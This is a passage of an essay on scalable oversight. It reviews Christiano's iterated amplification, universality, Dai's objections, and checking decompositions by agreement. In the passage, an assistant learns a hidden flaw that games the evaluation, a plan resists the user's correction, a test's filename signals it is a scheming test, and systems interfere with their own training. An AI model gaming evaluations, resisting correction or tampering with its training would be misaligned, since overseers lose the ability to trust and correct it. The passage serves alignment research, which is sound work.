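However, Christiano points out in the discussion of Irving and colleagues that imitating an expert exactly is generally much harder than doing the expert's task. An approximate imitation can lose what made the original succeed. A robot that roughly copies the movements for picking up a glass may not pick up the glass, and a model that roughly copies an overseer's questions about a transit system might leave out the one that mattered. Christiano therefore expected to need reinforcement learning as well as imitation, with the overseer's preferences as the reward.

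Learning from preferences lets the assistant improve on the overseer's ideas, since people can sometimes recognise a good question they would not have thought of. But a decomposition that only looks helpful gets the same reward as one that helps.

Measured results avoid the regress when a test can show which decomposition worked better, as it did for the repaired programs and for most of the recursive agents' tasks. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says the difficulty is finding suitable tasks, which should be real and too hard for people to judge without assistance, but still allow some way to tell whether the assistance helped. He suggests a randomised trial with deliberately altered answers. Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can count how many errors people find with and without help. The same design could compare two decompositions of a cost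 estimate that contains a planted mistake.

Planted mistakes may not resemble the ones an AI system makes on its own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A person is unlikely to make that mistake, and probably wouldn't think of planting it either.

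A developer could instead train the rule on tasks where results can be measured and use it on tasks where they can't. Bowkis and colleagues object to plans of this kind because developers cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. Good results on finished transit projects would be some evidence of how well the rule works on the new designs, but the overseer would still have to judge how strong that evidence is.

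### An overseer who knows what the assistant knows

The overseer could judge any decomposition if they knew everything relevant that the assistant knew when proposing it. Christiano tries to make this idea precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the estimates of an overseer who has help and 𝔼² for those of the computation under examination. Let 𝔼 stand for the estimates of whoever is deciding between them. The overseer *dominates* the computation, from that person's point of view, if

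𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. In other words, someone who learns what both of them think still goes with the overseer. In the example of the dying bees, suppose the assistant puts the chance that the supplier is to blame at 70% and the overseer puts it at 20%. Anyone who hears both figures should settle on about 20%, because they expect the overseer to have already taken into account whatever the assistant had noticed.

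No single overseer can dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation, ideally staying only slightly greater than the computation's own. He calls a scheme *universal* if its overseer, scaled in this way, dominates every computation.

A learned rule for decomposing is hard for such an overseer to check. Christiano considers a computation that searches for a program that fits past data and then applies it to new questions. The program may work for reasons nobody has stated, but the overseer can't ignore it, because its record is evidence that it works. An overseer with access to the same data might be able to check what the rule has learned. If the rule has learned to ask about suppliers early, the overseer could look through past investigations to see whether that question had helped. This is easier when the rule can be put into words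 than when it depends on thousands of small regularities.

The definition also depends on whose point of view 𝔼 represents. The city's engineers might believe that their overseer dominates the assistant, but a resident who knows something the engineers don't would have no reason to agree. Christiano hopes for a definition without this dependence but sees no immediate way to get one.

Universality would let people make a single judgement about the overseer instead of judging each decomposition. This seems an improvement, because people could work on that one judgement for years. It would still be hard to make. Christiano did not think any of the practical schemes he listed was likely to be universal without further mechanisms.

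### Skill that does not come apart

Christiano also doubts that a person could be a safe overseer if they might see any input at all, since some complex inputs would probably make people behave badly. He would limit each person to inputs small enough that they would respond reasonably to every one. The assistants would then have to split up large questions, including those about how to decompose, before anyone saw them.

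Wei Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that this would lose much of what the overseer knows. He compares it to translation. An experienced translator's skill is stored in the brain's neural connections, and a translator who sees one short phrase at a time, rather than whole sentences in context, can't use most of it. Dai thinks the same is true of breaking down a task, which requires understanding what the user meant, knowing how to do it, and keeping the user in control. People do all of this partly through judgement they can't put into words.

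Christiano had already accepted that splitting tasks would lose some abilities. His proposal, as Dai quotes it, leaves an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries. The system would have to make up for the lost abilities by consulting outside sources, such as texts or people. Dai replies that such an overseer would take language too literally and miss a sentence's second meaning. Learning from other people would lead to the same problem, since large inputs might corrupt them and small ones would not draw out what they know.

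Dai asked for an example and chose a 20-word sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It starts with "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to say that they could not keep still for long. Christiano's procedure for finding its meaning is roughly as follows:

1. Divide the list of words in two, trying each possible place.
2. Ask for the most plausible meanings of each part.
3. Ask what each pair of meanings could mean together, and how plausible that is.

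The obvious reading is that certain children could not sit still. Dai also had in mind a second reading, that undisciplined children in the class tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano was not sure his procedure could find this second reading without searching a very large database of usage or looking through similar meanings that a speaker might confuse with it.

A person could check any single step of this procedure, but there are almost 1.8 billion ways to keep dividing 20 words in two until only single words are left. Christiano accepts that working through the full tree takes exponential time, and relies on training to produce something faster.

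Dai wondered how a person could still understand the result after that training. Christiano answered that the system stores what it knows as large trees of messages. A model works with compressed versions of these trees, but an overseer can unpack them and read the messages to check what the model was working with. Unpacking them doesn't show how the model got from one compressed message to the next, because that skill is again in the weights. To check that step, the overseer would have to break it up as well and compare the results.

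Correcting the tree after a mistake is also difficult. Suppose one large subtree estimates how likely each meaning of an ambiguous sentence is, and the system then picks the wrong meaning for its translation. A programmer looking for the fault would check whether each intermediate result made sense, but Dai points out that this relies on the intuition about whole sentences that the scheme has given up. Another participant suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, at each level, which change to the sub-answers would have produced it. That might work for translation, where a customer can send back a corrected sentence, but it requires an outside measure of correctness.

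A decomposition that people can follow may also require the assistant to learn something harder than the original task. Dai observed that existing systems could already learn to translate, but as far as he knew they could not learn to use linguistics to reconstruct that ability. Christiano agreed that this extra difficulty was a general restriction on iterated amplification.

Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection". He conceded that a small starting set of abilities could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped to find a set that becomes more competent as copies work together, without starting to pursue goals in ways that the user could not correct. He wanted experiments on complex tasks to show whether the proposed decompositions worked. Dai still expects people who see only small pieces to lose too many of their abilities, while Christiano expects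 them to keep enough to recover the rest by working together.

### Sub-questions that look harmless

An overseer can also approve every sub-question and still get a dangerous decomposition. Christiano gives an example in the discussion of Irving and colleagues, in reply to a question about breaking codes. For any task *X*, an overseer could use these steps:

1. Solve *X*.
2. Solve *X* again.
3. Generate a random candidate solution.
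4. Evaluate all three and take the best.

Each step in the decomposition is clear and relevant, and together the steps are very likely to help, but they contain no information about how to do the task. If the assistant trains on the results, it is searching by trial and error for whatever scores well in the evaluation. Christiano says this is dangerous in the same way that reinforcement learning is.

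For example, suppose one random candidate in a thousand has a hidden flaw that makes the evaluation rank it above everything else. The assistant starts by answering at random and learns to reproduce the winners perfectly. About 0.3% of its answers have the flaw after one round, 12% after six, and 87% after ten. The four steps stay the same throughout, so an overseer who inspected only the decomposition would see no change.

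Christiano accepts that for some tasks there may be no alternative to trying things and seeing what works. The overseer would then have to make the candidates safe, either by controlling how the assistant generates them or by improving the evaluation. The city, for example, could accept only transit designs that come with a cost breakdown it can check.

In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano warns about another pair of sub-questions that look harmless, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" The answer to the first is only a guess, but the second treats it as settled, so the best plan may be one that stops the user from correcting the guess. Christiano recommends asking instead what to do given that this is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. The two versions of the second question differ by a few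 words, and an overseer who had not thought about the problem could easily approve the wrong one.

The overseer has to consider what effect the whole decomposition will have once an assistant trains on it because, as with obfuscated arguments, checking the pieces one by one isn't enough.

### Sub-questions that experts dispute

Some sub-questions are hard to check even individually. Bowkis and colleagues worry about assessing whether a new AI system is scheming. One sub-question in that assessment is how relevant an experiment is if the researchers ran it on a different model, which they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often such sub-questions are easier to judge than the whole assessment.

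They also describe how individually sound results can mislead when taken together. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the successor looks quite safe. But all ten might assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The papers can also share errors because the same model wrote them all, or because the reviewers have the same biases.

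An agent could pick out the few most important papers, so that people have less to combine. As Bowkis and colleagues note, people then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. The same regress therefore arises for the choice of evidence as for the choice of sub-questions.

### When two decompositions agree

An overseer who can't tell which of two decompositions is better could use both and compare the answers. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and each decomposition gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. An agreed answer is then wrong 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 6% of the time. The overseer can accept agreed answers with more confidence and look more closely at the 32% of cases where the answers differ.

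If the two decompositions always fail on the same questions, they always agree, so comparing them reveals no errors and the agreed answer is still wrong 20% of the time. The table also shows cases between independent errors (correlation 0) and fully shared errors (correlation 1).

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Answers disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 5.9% |
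| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The overseer normally sees only the third column. In this table, the agreed answers are less reliable when the decompositions disagree less, although that looks reassuring. An overseer who knew that each decomposition was wrong 20% of the time could work out the rest from the rate of disagreement, but measuring that 20% requires questions with known answers. Without such questions, the overseer learns only a lower bound on the average error rate. If the answers disagree 32% of the time, the two decompositions must be wrong at least 16% of the time on average, because at least one of them is wrong in every disagreement.

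Adding more decompositions helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If each decomposition gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, a unanimous answer from three would be wrong about 1.5% of the time if their errors were fully independent, but still 20% of the time if they all made the same errors.

For the transit question, the tree that starts with usefulness and the tree that starts with residents look quite different, but the same assistant would answer both, probably from the same population forecast. Using a different model and a separate forecast for one of them would probably do more to make their errors independent than rewording the sub-questions. The overseer would also have to avoid rewarding agreement, because a rule rewarded for agreeing with another decomposition could succeed by learning to make the same mistakes.

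Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight schemes on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. Non-experts could run both decompositions, and experts could then check how often the answers were wrong when the two agreed, which would give an estimate of how far the errors are shared. The estimate might not hold for harder questions or newer systems, because the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly. For example, many safety results might depend on a system being unable to interfere with its own training. If a new system learned to do so, all of those results would fail together.
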